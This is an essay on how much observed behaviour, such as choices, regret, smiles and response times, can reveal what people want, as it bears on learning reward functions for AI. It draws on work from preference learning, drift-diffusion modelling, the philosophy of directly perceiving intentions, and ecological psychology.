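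In his example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and then says that they are happy or unhappy with the gift. He treats both statements as acts with no built-in meaning, which the person may like or dislike performing. Suppose the person says "happy" after receiving the sword and "unhappy" after receiving the phone. If they are fully rational, we can infer that they like saying "happy" when they have a sword and dislike saying it when they have a phone, but we can't infer whether they want the sword.

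The premise about regret establishes that the person wants the sword at least as much as the phone, but the evidence still fits a fully anti-rational planner. On that reading, the person wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails at the lie every time.

Armstrong then lets the person act to make getting the sword more or less likely. A person who later claims to have wanted it looks rational if they tried to get it and anti-rational if they avoided it. Someone could also be competent at speaking and hopeless at choosing actions, or the reverse, but a planner with such a mixture takes longer to describe. So a preference for simplicity, which does not help by itself, starts to help once another premise fixes what one kind of output means.

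But regret isn't always sincere. Armstrong mentions a person thanking a beloved but formal relative for a present. We could make exceptions for these cases, but a premise with a long list of exceptions is no longer simple, and the observer again has difficulty telling complicated biases from complicated wants. A commenter on the post imagines someone who regrets every choice they make, so that an observer could learn nothing about their preferences from their regret.

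These exceptions also count against treating the assumption as a definition. If the grandson's wants were by definition whatever he says he wants, he couldn't thank his grandmother insincerely. Armstrong accepts that we should judge a definition by whether it gives a good account of human reward, and he thinks this one only partly does. But we can only judge that if we have some other understanding of what people want. It seems better to treat regret as evidence and the assumption about it as a claim that can be wrong, even if nobody can test it from behaviour alone.

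The second post, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, extends the idea to everything people say about their values. People lie and deceive themselves, so one might train a system to discount lies using a database of statements that others have labelled as lies. Armstrong points out that these labels are also human answers. If we can't trust someone who says "I am not racist", asking them whether they were telling the truth doesn't help much.

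Armstrong suggests starting from emotions and from the stories people tell about themselves. His example is anchoring, the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay. In a second version, the seller compliments or insults the buyers instead, and their offers shift by the same amount. In a third, the exchange is broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the shift a bias in the version with numbers and perfectly rational in the broadcast one, with the private insult somewhere in between. The price changes by the same amount each time, so these judgements depend on whether we think people have feelings or a reputation at stake, and whether we count those as worth wanting.

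A commenter adds that the same goes for money pumps, which are series of trades that leave someone with inconsistent preferences steadily poorer. Economists often use them to prove that such preferences are irrational, but a person who enjoyed making the trades would be paying for entertainment. We can call the losses a mistake only if we have a view about what people care about. We can get part of that view from emotions, but Armstrong admits that different people and cultures would fill it in very differently.

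### Writing the link down

Linking assumptions are easier to criticise when they are explicit. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way of writing them down, which they developed for robots that learn what people want from many kinds of feedback. They treat every signal as a choice. For each one, the designer specifies a set C of options that the person could have taken, and a grounding function ψ that translates each option into an outcome that the reward function r can evaluate. The person is noisily rational, as in the earlier models, so the probability of option c is

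P(c | r, C) = exp(k r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(k r(ψ(b)))

where the sum runs over every option b in C, and k measures how reliably the person takes better options. The robot combines this probability with its prior over reward functions to work out which ones have become more likely.

When a person switches a robot off, the method treats her as choosing between two robot behaviours. Pressing the button selects what the robot had done so far, followed by standing still, and leaving it alone selects what the robot was about to do. The robot should therefore infer that she probably prefers that it stop. Jeon and colleagues also apply the method to a row of shoes by the front door. Somebody must have made the effort to line them up, so their position is evidence of what the people in the house want.

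One can write Ruth's smile in the same form, following the paper's treatment of reward and punishment. She can smile, which translates into the drink she has, or frown, which translates into the drink she expected. If coffee is worth 0.6 to her, tea is worth 0.2, and k is 3.5, she smiles about 80% of the time when she gets coffee instead of the tea she expected.

The formula also allows the reversed reading, because it contains k and r only as a product, so changing the sign of both changes no prediction. Jeon and colleagues exclude this reading by treating k as a degree of rationality. They derive the formula by supposing that a person's choices are on average within some fixed distance of the best available, and otherwise as random as possible, which already assumes that people do fairly well by their own standards. Adding more kinds of feedback, each with its own k, can show whether smiles,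 words and choices indicate the same preferences, but not whether the person has those preferences.

A mistake about the options can mislead an observer as much as a mistake about k, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may get an unobserved set of options wrong. Suppose the waiter is standing over Ruth and she is too polite to frown. Smiling is then her only option, so it has a probability of 1 under every reward function and is no evidence of which one is hers. An observer who thinks she could have frowned will wrongly take her smile as evidence that she likes tea.

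*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports studies of whether people can be influenced to express preferences in the way the designer's model assumes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgements. If this influence works, it makes the linking assumption truer, but the designer still has to choose which model people should conform to.

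### Signals that people can't control

Nobody chooses to blush or have a racing pulse, so these signals exclude the rival who puts on a face to mislead, but not the reversed Ruth, who isn't performing. Displeasure makes her smile, and a reflex could link the two just as well as it could link pleasure and smiling. The observer needs to know how the signal is produced. That is a fact about bodies, so the observer might learn it from something other than her behaviour.

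Armstrong suggests looking for the brain and body correlates of genuine regret. To find them, researchers would need cases already sorted into genuine and insincere, and sorting them by asking people assumes that the answers are true. It would be better to start with a case where we have other grounds for saying what someone wants. A person who hasn't drunk for a day almost certainly wants water, and we can infer this from what bodies need. If a signal appears in 80% of thirsty people who are handed water and 30% of people who have just had plenty, we know whether it is evidence for or against wanting, at least for water.

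This is a real constraint from outside, and it makes the reversal of everything Ruth does look much less credible. But it rests on a premise that fails for someone who is fasting for religious reasons. It is also unclear how far the signal carries over to other wants. For the man reaching for the beer, a bodily sign of wanting a drink would be strong whether he is contented or struggling to stay sober. He feels the urge to drink on both readings. They differ on whether that urge counts as part of what he wants, and measuring it better doesn't settle that.

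### How long a choice takes

Response times are the signal with the best-developed theory, partly because researchers can test how they vary with the difference between two options in cases where that difference is known. When people judge which of two numbers is larger, they respond faster the further apart the numbers are. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, review this and similar evidence, including studies of favourite colours and risky choices, where researchers must estimate the difference in value from ratings or other choices. The usual explanation is that similar values take longer to tell apart.

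Choices alone don't show which option a person prefers on average. Suppose that how much Ruth likes each drink varies from day to day. On six days out of ten she likes coffee better by 1, and on the other four she likes tea better by 3. She chooses coffee more often, but on average tea is better by 0.6. An observer who sees only her choices can't rule this out. Choice frequencies are known to reveal no preference unless one assumes something about how the variation is distributed, and most economists assume that it is symmetric. In a more realistic example from the paper, a person whose attitude to risk varies chooses a safe payment over a lottery 60% of the time, although the lottery has the higher average value for them. An observer who assumed symmetry would wrongly conclude that this person prefers the safe payment on average.

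The premise that larger differences produce faster choices can expose such cases. On Ruth's tea days the difference is large, so she should choose quickly. Let p be the probability of choosing x over y. Let F_x(t) be the share of her choices of x that she has made by time t, and F_y(t) the same for y. The main theorem of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues is that her average value for x is at least as high as for y if

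F_y(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) F_x(t) for every t

In other words, within any time limit, she must have chosen x at least as often as y. Suppose her six coffee choices take one second each and her four tea choices take three. Coffee leads six to zero at a limit of two seconds and six to four at a limit of four, so the theorem implies that she prefers coffee. If instead the tea choices take one second and the coffee choices three, tea leads four to zero at two seconds, but coffee leads by the end. The condition then fails for both drinks and the observer should draw no conclusion, which is the right result for a woman who likes tea better on average.

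The proof translates response times into differences. If every choice within two seconds comes from a difference of at least some size, then counting those choices amounts to counting differences of at least that size. The condition therefore means that, for every size, differences at least that large are at least as common in favour of x as in favour of y, so the average can't favour y. The observer needs to know only that quicker choices come from larger differences, not what size of difference corresponds to two seconds.

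The condition is also less demanding than it looks. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that it always finds the correct preference if the variation is symmetric, so an observer who believes in symmetry loses nothing by using it. An observer who assumes symmetry can also learn about choices that Ruth has never faced. If she chooses coffee over tea slowly and coffee over cocoa quickly, tea must be closer to coffee than cocoa is, and she prefers tea to cocoa. When her choices vary, the observer has to compare the times by which a fraction (1 − p)/p of her coffee choices have occurred, rather than the average times, where p is the proportion of times she chooses coffee in each pairing. If she chooses coffee 80% of the time, that fraction is a quarter.

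A stronger assumption, that the variation has the same shape for every pair, yields exact predictions. Suppose she chooses coffee over cocoa 90% of the time and tea over cocoa 75% of the time. The observer calculates 1 / (2 × 0.75), which is two-thirds, and finds the response time within which she makes that fraction of her choices of tea over cocoa. If she makes five-sixths of her choices of coffee over cocoa within the same time, she should choose coffee over tea with probability 0.9 × 5/6, or 75%.

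How much the observer can conclude depends on what he assumes about how differences in value affect response times. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) work this out in general in *Time is Knowledge*. An observer who knows exactly how differences translate into times can recover the whole distribution of differences. If he knows only that larger differences produce faster choices, he can establish much less, and to find which option is better on average he must also assume that the relationship is the same for both options. That assumption fails if Ruth has to walk round the counter to reach the tea, because her tea choices will be slow for a reason unrelated to her preferences. Benkert and colleagues also apply the method to happiness surveys, where people might report their happiness on a scale that flattens out at the top. They could not reject the hypothesis that extra income adds less happiness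 the more one already has. In *Who Likes It More?*, Alos Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) also use response times to measure and correct for systematic distortions in survey answers.

### Separating strength of preference from caution

Psychologists' standard model of choice and timing is more specific. In the drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence for one option or the other until the total reaches a barrier. The drift v is the average rate at which evidence builds up, which the models discussed here set equal to the difference in reward between the options. The barrier a is the amount of evidence the person requires, so a cautious person has a high one. With the noise fixed at one unit, the probability of choosing the better option and the mean time to choose are

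P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

E[T] = a tanh(av) / v

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that rises from 0 towards 1. Choices depend only on the product of v and a, so they can't separate a strong preference from a lack of caution, but timing can.

| | Drift v | Barrier a | Chooses the better option | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference, little caution | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
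| Weak preference, more caution | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

We can recover the first two columns from the data by coding each choice as 1 for the better option and −1 for the worse. The average choice is 0.76 in both rows, and dividing it by the mean time gives v/a, which is 1 in the top row and 0.25 in the bottom row. The choice frequencies give av, which is 1 in both rows. Multiplying av by v/a gives v², and dividing av by v/a gives a².

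This reduces underdetermination, because many combinations of preference and caution fit the choices alone, but only one fits both the choices and the times. That result depends on the model being right, however. The recorded time includes reading the question and pressing a key, so the observer has to subtract the time these take. The unit of noise is also a convention, because doubling the drift, the barrier and the noise together leaves every choice and time unchanged. The model therefore measures a preference only relative to the person's own noise. To conclude that Ruth likes coffee more than her husband does, an observer has to assume that they are equally noisy.

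Response times are especially useful when preferences are strong. With the barrier at 1, someone with a drift of 2 chooses the better option 98.2% of the time, and someone with a drift of 3 does so 99.8% of the time. It would take a great many choices to tell these two people apart, but their mean response times, 0.48 and 0.33, are much easier to distinguish.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, turn this into a method for learning a reward function from many different comparisons. Each comparison may appear only once, so the method has to estimate its mean response time, and it is designed so that small errors in that estimate have almost no effect on the result. They prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error from learning with choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error from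 learning with response times as well grows far more slowly. If the barrier is unknown, the method recovers only v/a, which is enough to rank options.

In one test with an unknown barrier, adding response times cut the mean squared error from 13.1 to 9.3 when the barrier was low and from 20.2 to 10.1 when it was high. Gains were also large in the largest test, which used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images that people had compared. But Sawarni and colleagues simulated the choices and times in all these tests with the drift-diffusion model, so the results are good evidence that the method works if people follow that model, but don't show whether people follow it.

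Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, used an experiment in which 100 people each made about 141 choices between a sum of money now and ten dollars later. For each person, they fitted the model to the first 100 choices and predicted the rest. The error rate was 6.3% with response times and 7.5% without them. This improvement is small, about half a choice in forty, though predictions from choices alone already left little room for improvement. Adding response times changed the estimates of what people valued more noticeably, making almost 90% of the participants look more patient.

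Echenique and colleagues also show that the ratio of average choice to average time still equals v/a if people start each decision leaning slightly one way or the other, provided these leanings average out to zero. This matters because the basic model predicts that wrong choices take as long as right ones, and experiments often find otherwise.

*Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* describes an experiment in which people chose between money now and money later. Discount rates estimated from response times alone were nearly the same as those estimated from choices. People are slowest when two offers are about equally good, so their slowest choices show where they are indifferent. The result is strong evidence of a link between response time and value. But someone with exactly reversed preferences would be indifferent between the same offers and slow at the same points.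 We know which offer people prefer because we see what they choose, or because we assume they would like more money.

### When the link is weak

Large collections of human judgements rarely come from one person in a quiet laboratory, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes much less about timing. It divides the comparisons into groups within which faster answers should indicate stronger preferences, such as one group per person. Within each group it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest, then fits a reward function whose differences follow that ranking. The method needs no formula relating response time to strength of preference. When answers are grouped by person, slow readers do no harm because the method never compares their times with those of fast readers.

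With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of the standard method, which uses choices alone, with only 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried it with real times from MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of answers from language models. There it did not help, because response times were not a useful signal of how strong a preference was. They suggest this was because the workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, so the recorded times covered much more than the decision. This is plausible, but it also shows how easily a link between response time and strength of preference that holds in the laboratory can disappear.

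Agreement between people worked better. Each comparison in MultiPref has four judgements, and when Kaufmann and colleagues treated unanimous verdicts as stronger than split ones, accuracy on a separate test rose by 3.0 percentage points. Asking workers directly whether their preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. But agreement across a group doesn't measure how strongly each person feels, since four people may agree that one answer is better when none of them has a strong preference.

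### What timing can't separate

All of these methods assume that people tend to choose what they value more. The formula for the mean time gives the same result for v and −v, so timing doesn't show which option a person values more. Suppose Ruth's double has the opposite values, gathers evidence about which drink is better, and then takes the worse one. She makes the same choices as Ruth and takes just as long over them.

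A more realistic worry is that something other than a want speeds up the choice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that impulsive tendencies complicate the interpretation of response times. If Ruth copies her husband by reflex on most mornings, her tea choices are both frequent and fast, and their condition would imply that she prefers tea. Under the drift-diffusion model, an observer might detect the reflex if it acts as a head start towards tea, because it would then make her tea choices faster than her coffee choices, while a preference for tea makes both equally fast. But if seeing her husband's cup makes tea seem better throughout the decision, it changes the drift, and her response times are the same as if she preferred tea.

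Suppose the man with the beer decides faster the larger the difference between the values his planner compares. If he simply likes beer, the difference is 0.7 when the bottle is on the table and 0.4 when it is in the cellar, so he should decide faster when it is on the table. If he wants to stay sober and his planner adds 1 to the value of anything within reach, the difference is 0.3 when the bottle is on the table and 0.7 when it is in the cellar, so he should decide faster when it is in the cellar. A friend who timed him could therefore tell these two readings apart, although his choices are the same on both.

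But if he decides faster at the table, the friend can rule out that version of the struggling drinker, though not one for whom the planner's bonus is 1.4 and fetching a bottle from the cellar is worth 0.5 instead of 0.2. This second version has the same differences as the contented drinker, 0.7 and 0.4, but still wants to stay sober. To rule him out, the friend would need to know how strong temptation is, or whether it works by giving the beer a head start, and the friend can't learn either from the drinker's choices and timing without a further assumption.

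## Philosophical arguments that intentions can be seen

Gallagher, Zahavi and Krueger think that we can see many intentions and emotions directly. They therefore reject the assumption, made by a friend who times the beer drinker's decisions, that the man's wants are hidden and that his choices, smiles and response times are clues to them. If they are right, some questions about hidden wants may rest on a mistake. But most of their arguments are about whether we can see intentions at all, and whether we need inference to do so. Answering those questions doesn't settle how many different intentions fit the same behaviour.

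### The phenomenological case

The argument starts by rejecting what Krueger calls the unobservability principle, the claim that mental states are inside the head and so only their owner can perceive them. The two standard accounts of how we understand other people have mostly accepted it. Theory-theorists think we apply an informal theory of how minds work, and simulation theorists think we use our own minds as a model of the other person's. Gallagher, in *Direct perception in the intersubjective context*, opposes both because they treat perception alone as not enough to understand other people. Early in the twentieth century, the phenomenologist Max Scheler had argued that we are acquainted with another person's joy in his laughter and his shame in his blushing. He thought people denied this only because they held a theory of perception that ruled it out.

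Rejecting the principle doesn't explain how a mental state could be visible. The philosopher Joel Smith compares someone's misery to the back of an apple. We see only the front, but we experience a whole apple because we expect the back to come into view if we turn it. Similarly, we see a frown and experience the person as miserable because we expect the rest of her behaviour to fit. Krueger objects that on this account we still see only behaviour. He proposes instead that expressive behaviour is literally part of some mental states, which also have neural, bodily and felt parts that onlookers don't see.

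His evidence comes from people who can't express emotion normally. Some people with Moebius syndrome, whose faces are paralysed from birth, describe their emotions as faint. One reported thinking happy or sad more than feeling it. Another said that she began to feel emotions only after copying the expressions of people she saw on holiday in Spain. A man with temporary facial paralysis described an "emotional limbo" that lifted as his face recovered. This is reasonable evidence that expressing an emotion affects how it feels, but it doesn't show that the expression is part of the emotion. Losing a cause can also weaken its effect, as when giving up coffee may make someone less alert.

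In *Social Constraints on the Direct Perception of Emotions and Intentions*, Gallagher and Varga (2013) make a similar claim about intentions. They follow Elisabeth Pacherie in distinguishing three kinds. A distal intention is a plan for later, such as buying a car next week. A present intention guides what someone is doing now, such as going to the dealer and kicking some tyres. A motor intention specifies the precise movements, such as how the person stands to kick. Gallagher and Varga think we can see present and motor intentions but may have to infer distal ones. They don't claim that we can see beliefs or thoughts.

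Their best example is a philosopher who reaches for her coffee while absorbed in a problem, without having decided to take a drink. She can give a reason afterwards if asked, but they argue that the only intention she had while her hand was moving was the one visible in the movement, and that an observer who looks for a further intention behind it is inventing one.

The last premise is that perception is rich enough to pick all this up. Gallagher and Varga call this smart perception. Someone looking into a gym sees a woman exercising, without first seeing moving limbs and then working out what the movements are for, though someone unfamiliar with yoga might have to ask what she is doing. They argue that learning to recognise such activities changes perception itself, much as a page of Cyrillic looks different once you can read it. They accept that the brain may use unconscious inferences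 to find edges and shapes, but deny that it needs another inference to get from the behaviour to the intention.

### Three separate claims

The claim that we see intentions directly can mean that the experience feels immediate, that no inference takes place, or that the behaviour fits only one mental state. Lo Presti (2020), in *Leave inference alone*, treats the absence of inference as an important part of the theory of direct perception. But even if no inference takes place, behaviour can still underdetermine the mental state.

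A bathroom scale, for example, makes no inferences, but the push on its spring has many possible causes. A light person on Earth and a much more massive person on the Moon could push it equally hard. The manufacturer marked the dial for use on Earth, and the scale gives a single correct reading only because of that constraint. Conversely, evidence with only one possible cause can still require inference. A detective may need a long chain of reasoning to get from a fingerprint to the only person who could have left it.

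Lavelle (2012), a critic of direct perception, agrees in *Theory-Theory and the Direct Perception of Mental States* that we rarely notice ourselves working out what others want. Spaulding, another critic, points out in *On Whether We Can See Intentions* that opponents of direct perception can accept this description of experience. The table shows each author's position.

| | It feels immediate | No inference takes place | The behaviour fits only one state |
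|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher and Varga | Yes | Yes, beyond what vision itself may need | Not always from movement alone; context narrows it |
| Zahavi | Yes | Yes, even where context matters | Not claimed |
| Krueger | Yes | Yes, for some states | No; ambiguous behaviour needs other methods |
| Lavelle | Yes | No | No |
| Spaulding | Often | For motor intentions at most | Not for present or distal intentions |

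Only the last column is relevant to whether direct perception escapes underdetermination, and no one in the table claims that it does for movement in general. An account that only describes how perception feels doesn't address the problem because, as noted earlier, a mistake can feel just as immediate.

Gallagher and Varga come closest to the claim in the last column. They accept that movements may be partly underdetermined and reply that "pragmatic and social contexts add specification". Context narrows the possibilities, but an observer has to assume something about the person's planner to use it, as with the guest's empty glass. According to Spaulding, Zahavi argues that using context doesn't make perception inferential, because we also use context to see a coffee cup. He may be right, but an observer can still depend on an assumption without inferring anything from it, as the scale depends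 on Earth's gravity.

### What seeing a part can settle

In 2011 Pierre Jacob posed a dilemma for the phenomenologists. If behaviour makes up the mental state, their view is a crude behaviourism. If it doesn't, we see only behaviour, and the mind remains hidden. Krueger replies that behaviour can be part of a mental state without being all of it, as the tip of an iceberg is part of the iceberg. To those who demand something more direct, Zahavi answers that we needn't measure all knowledge of minds against introspection. There may be no more direct way of knowing that someone else is in pain than seeing him writhe.

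These are good answers to Jacob, but the iceberg analogy avoids behaviourism by making behaviour only part of a mental state, and this brings underdetermination back. If behaviour were the whole of a mental state, two people who behaved alike in every respect would be in the same state, and an observer would have nothing further to identify. Once part of the state is hidden, two states can share a visible part and differ in the rest, as may be true of the contented drinker and the struggling one.

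William McNeill doubts that seeing a part is enough for seeing the whole, since we can see some trees without seeing the wood they belong to. Søren Overgaard answers that a wood is a mere collection, whereas a mental state is an organised whole with essential components. Krueger illustrates this with his own university, Exeter. A visitor can see the university by seeing its main buildings, but not by seeing only a pebble from outside his office.

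Even if Overgaard is right that the friend sees the drinker's mental state by seeing an essential part of it, the friend may not know which state it is. Lavelle uses Fred Dretske's distinction between seeing a thing and seeing it as what it is. Astronomers saw Uranus for years and took it for a star, until William Herschel noticed that it didn't move like one. The argument about parts and wholes is about whether the friend sees a mental state, but he also needs to recognise it as contentment or as a lost struggle.

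Ken Aizawa points to surgical patients who were awake and in great pain while a drug kept them from moving. Krueger replies that if behaviour is only part of a mental state, we should expect the other parts to continue without it. His view is consistent with the case, but a surgeon may see the same thing whether a motionless patient is unconscious or in agony. The case also limits what the evidence from facial paralysis can show, because severe pain can persist without outward expression.

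### Which intentions are visible

Spaulding's main objection is that defenders of direct perception don't say what kind of intention they mean. If they mean motor intentions, she accepts that we probably see hand movements as grasping or pushing without inference. But she considers this banal, because even a modern follower of Descartes could accept it and still hold that we infer the rest of the mind. If they mean present or distal intentions, she finds the claim highly implausible.

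In her example, a woman reaches for a phone on her father's birthday. Even an observer who knows the date and knows she is reliable about birthdays can't tell from the reach that she means to call him, because she might be about to do any of several other things. And if the phone is missing or something distracts her, she may have the intention and show no sign of it.

Gallagher and Varga say explicitly that we see present intentions as well as motor ones. They argue that in cases like the philosopher's coffee, the present intention may be nothing more than the motor one. This seems right for some habitual actions, but it doesn't apply to reaching for the phone, because the same reach might begin a call to her father or to a taxi company.

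Spaulding also considers whether beliefs about intentions could be basic perceptual beliefs, which a perceptual system produces automatically and without relying on other beliefs. She argues that beliefs about motor intentions qualify but beliefs about present intentions don't, because we infer present intentions. For example, if a woman in a restaurant is rummaging in her bag, we may notice that the waiter has just brought the bill and conclude that she wants her wallet. Her argument about present intentions is weaker, because the fact that we sometimes infer them doesn't show that we always do. A regular customer might just see the woman as looking for her wallet.

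But the regular would have learned to see people who rummage after the bill arrives as looking for their wallets, because they usually are. If this woman is looking for her pills, he will misread her just as quickly. He can skip the inference only because most customers behave as he expects, so by the test for relocating the problem, this case relocates it.

The first half of Spaulding's dilemma is also less damaging than it seems. If we can see even motor intentions, then some mental states are observable, as the phenomenologists set out to show against the unobservability principle. But seeing someone's motor intentions would not be enough for us to know whether they want to stay sober.

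### Theory inside perception

Lavelle divides direct perception into a weak claim about conscious experience and a strong claim about the processes behind it. Theory-theorists can accept the weak claim, because they hold that an unconscious theory makes the experience possible, not that people consciously infer each other's wants. Lavelle compares this to a doctor who looks at red spots on an arm and sees shingles, while her patient sees only spots. The doctor needs a theory of viruses to see the shingles, but she doesn't go through a further step of reasoning after looking.

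In rejecting the strong claim, Lavelle states the underdetermination problem outright. Bob may pick up a cup to drink from it, to throw it at someone or to tidy it away. The movement fits all three, and the light that reaches the observer's eye also fits more than one scene. Following Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, Lavelle concludes that an unconscious inference must fill the gap. (Ecological psychologists deny that there is such a gap in an animal's normal surroundings.)

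Something besides the behaviour must determine which goal a person perceives, but it needn't be an inference. The bathroom scale turns an ambiguous push into a single weight reading because of how it was made. Gallagher and Varga answer Lavelle similarly. She proposes that the brain combines representations of the movement and of local customs, then works out the best explanation. They reply that experience may instead have changed the perceptual and motor areas themselves, so the brain needs no separate premise about customs.

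This disagreement matters for psychology but makes little difference to underdetermination. Lavelle imagines an observer whose people always toss their first cup of tea over their shoulders. When he sees Bob pick up his cup at a tea party, he expects Bob to throw the tea, while an English observer expects Bob to drink it. Both see the same movement and the same table, but they expect different things because they were brought up differently. This relocates the underdetermination problem, whether their brains store their upbringing as a theory or in the tuning of their visual and motor systems.

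### Pretence and mistakes

Another objection to direct perception is that people can hide their feelings and fake intentions. If a man can smile while furious, perhaps we only ever see the smile. Gallagher and Varga reply that we also make mistakes about ordinary objects, and nobody concludes that we can't see them directly. They add that suspicion of deceit usually begins with something we notice in the person's behaviour, and that people can sometimes detect pretence from movement alone, as when someone pretends that a suitcase is heavy.

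The reply about error is sound as far as knowledge is concerned. A man who recognises his wife at the station knows it is her, even though a perfect double would have fooled him. He doesn't need to have ruled out every imaginable double, as long as there are none around. By the same standard, Ruth's friends can know that she wants coffee without having disproved the reversed reading, that she wants tea and always acts against that desire.

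But this defence doesn't show that Ruth's behaviour fits only one want. It allows for knowledge of what she wants despite underdetermination, provided that self-defeating doubles are rare or absent. Misreading Ruth also differs from mistaking a stage-set house for a real one. Someone on the street can discover the mistake about the house by walking round it, but no further observation of Ruth's behaviour would expose the reversed reading.

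Defenders of direct perception can claim that people often know what others intend, provided the world contains few deceivers and no reversed agents. This is a strong position for everyday life. They can instead claim that the behaviour itself rules out rival intentions, but the fallible cases don't support that claim.

### Whether culture supplies a prior

Gallagher and Varga raise a further difficulty for their own view. People recognise the emotions and intentions of members of their own culture more accurately than those of outsiders. Some of this may be due to unfamiliarity, since groups express emotions in slightly different ways. But negative beliefs about a group also interfere with recognising what its members feel, and the more strongly people dehumanise a group, the less easily they grasp its members' intentions. A critic could take this as evidence that what we see depends on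 a theory about other groups.

They answer that culture transforms perception itself rather than adding inferences to it. Someone brought up to despise a group has been conditioned, in their words, "to directly perceive others as non-persons", not taught to reason badly about them. They also use the findings against the rival idea that evolution gave everyone the same fixed module for understanding minds, because such a module should work the same way whoever is being observed.

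This concedes a prior in the sense used here, since a prior can be learned and needn't be a conscious belief. Observers read the same expression differently when their history changes, which is the test for relocation. Gallagher and Varga would probably reject the word "prior", much as Warren does for ecological constraints. But their objection is that the assumption doesn't take the form of a theory, and they insist that culture shapes what people see.

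If a bigot directly perceives other people as non-persons, as this concession allows, then direct perception can be systematically wrong, and a defender can't cite directness as a reason to trust it. The bigot is wrong because the people he looks at do have thoughts and feelings. A defender can say that a better-trained observer could have seen these all along. That seems true, but the defender then needs a way to tell good training from bad that doesn't rely on how direct the perception seems to the observer.

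A prior that works inside perception can be harder to correct than one that people hold openly. Gallagher and Varga take an example from Susanna Siegel of a vain performer, to whom the faces in the audience never look disapproving. Suppose she starts with odds of nine to one that the audience likes her and, as in the earlier example of Ruth, the probability of a smile is 0.8 from someone who is pleased and 0.3 from someone who isn't. She looks at three neutral faces. If neutral faces are equally likely whether or not the audience likes her, her odds should stay at nine to one. But if her confidence makes all three look like smiles, and she counts each as independent evidence, her odds rise to about 171 to one. She has used her prior twice, because it shaped how the faces looked to her and she then treated their appearance as new evidence.

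### Goals that are in the behaviour

The case for dissolving the problem is strongest for unplanned actions, which is where Gallagher and Varga make it. When the philosopher reaches for her coffee, an observer could propose that she really wants to avoid coffee and has a planner that reverses her wants. The theorem allows this reading. But if her movement constitutes her motor intention, then at that level no hidden variable distinguishes this reading from the ordinary one, that she wants coffee. Two people who make exactly the same movement have the same motor intention, and an observer sees that intention by seeing the movement.

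However, people can fail to do what they intend. Suppose the philosopher misjudges the distance and knocks the cup over. If her intention were nothing but her movement, she would have intended to knock it over. Gallagher and Varga also accept that the person's goal, the situation and the mechanics of the body jointly shape a movement. A slow reach might come from reluctance, a full cup or a stiff shoulder, so it seems wrong to identify the movement with just one of the things that shaped it.

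A defender could answer that the intention is in a longer pattern of behaviour. The philosopher misses, corrects her reach, finds the handle and brings the cup to her mouth. If someone moves the cup, her hand follows it. Gallagher and Varga describe intentions as involving feedback that extends into the world, which fits this answer. On this view, her goal is whatever her corrections tend towards, and anyone who watches long enough can see it without needing to ask which further state inside her made it the goal.

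This account is plausible for immediate outcomes, and it may dissolve much of the problem for them, because it ties the word "goal" to what someone's behaviour reliably brings about, including what it would have brought about if things had gone differently. A single glimpse of a reach doesn't show all that, so an observer still has to fill in the rest from experience, but the rest is further behaviour rather than a hidden cause.

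The same move is much less attractive for reward functions, because it would mean that two people with the same policy always want the same things. If the contented drinker and the struggling one behaved alike in every possible situation, they would not differ at all, and the friend's question about whether to carry the beer upstairs or clear the table would have no answer. Some behaviourists might accept this. Krueger can't easily do so, because he replies to Jacob that mental states have felt and bodily parts that no onlooker sees. On his account, drinking contentedly and losing a struggle could still feel quite different to the man, even if nothing he ever did showed which it was.

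## The ecological claim that movement specifies its causes, and the test of deception

Gallagher and Varga hold that context narrows the range of intentions a movement could express, but they don't say how much or why. Ecological psychologists answer more explicitly with the idea of specification, which means that a pattern of stimulation has only one possible source in an animal's normal surroundings. James Gibson developed the idea for surfaces, distances and moving objects. Sverker Runeson and Gunilla Frykholm later extended it to people, arguing that a person's movements specify their causes, including what the person expects and intends. The evidence for this is good when the causes are forces acting on the body but much weaker when they are goals, as research on feints in sport shows.

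### The electric fish and the metal sphere

Textbooks usually describe vision as an ill-posed problem, one without a unique solution. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image, so the usual conclusion is that an observer needs prior knowledge to choose between them. Gibson thought this circular, because it explains our knowledge of the world by supposing that we already have some. Warren states Gibson's alternative as the hypothesis that whenever an animal successfully perceives a property of its surroundings, some pattern of stimulation, however complex, specifies that property. The hypothesis doesn't imply that animals can perceive everything, or that every property has such a pattern.

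Warren's best example is an African fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, which senses objects up to 12 cm away by electricity. An organ in its tail produces weak pulses, and thousands of receptors in its skin register how nearby objects distort the electric field. Each object casts a kind of electric shadow on the skin. The shadow is wider if the object is larger or further away. Its peak is weaker if the object is smaller or further away, and also varies with the material. So the fish can't judge an object's distance from the width or the peak alone.

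The fish can get the distance by comparing the peak with the edge. More distant objects have shadows with blurrier edges relative to their peaks. If a is the height of the peak and s is the steepest slope at the edge, then for most objects, whatever their size, shape or material, the distance D follows

D ∝ a / s

The biologist Gerhard von der Emde and his colleagues trained fish to swim towards the nearer of two objects, and the ratio of slope to peak closely predicted the fish's choices. The distance then determines the size, which is proportional to the width of the shadow divided by the distance.

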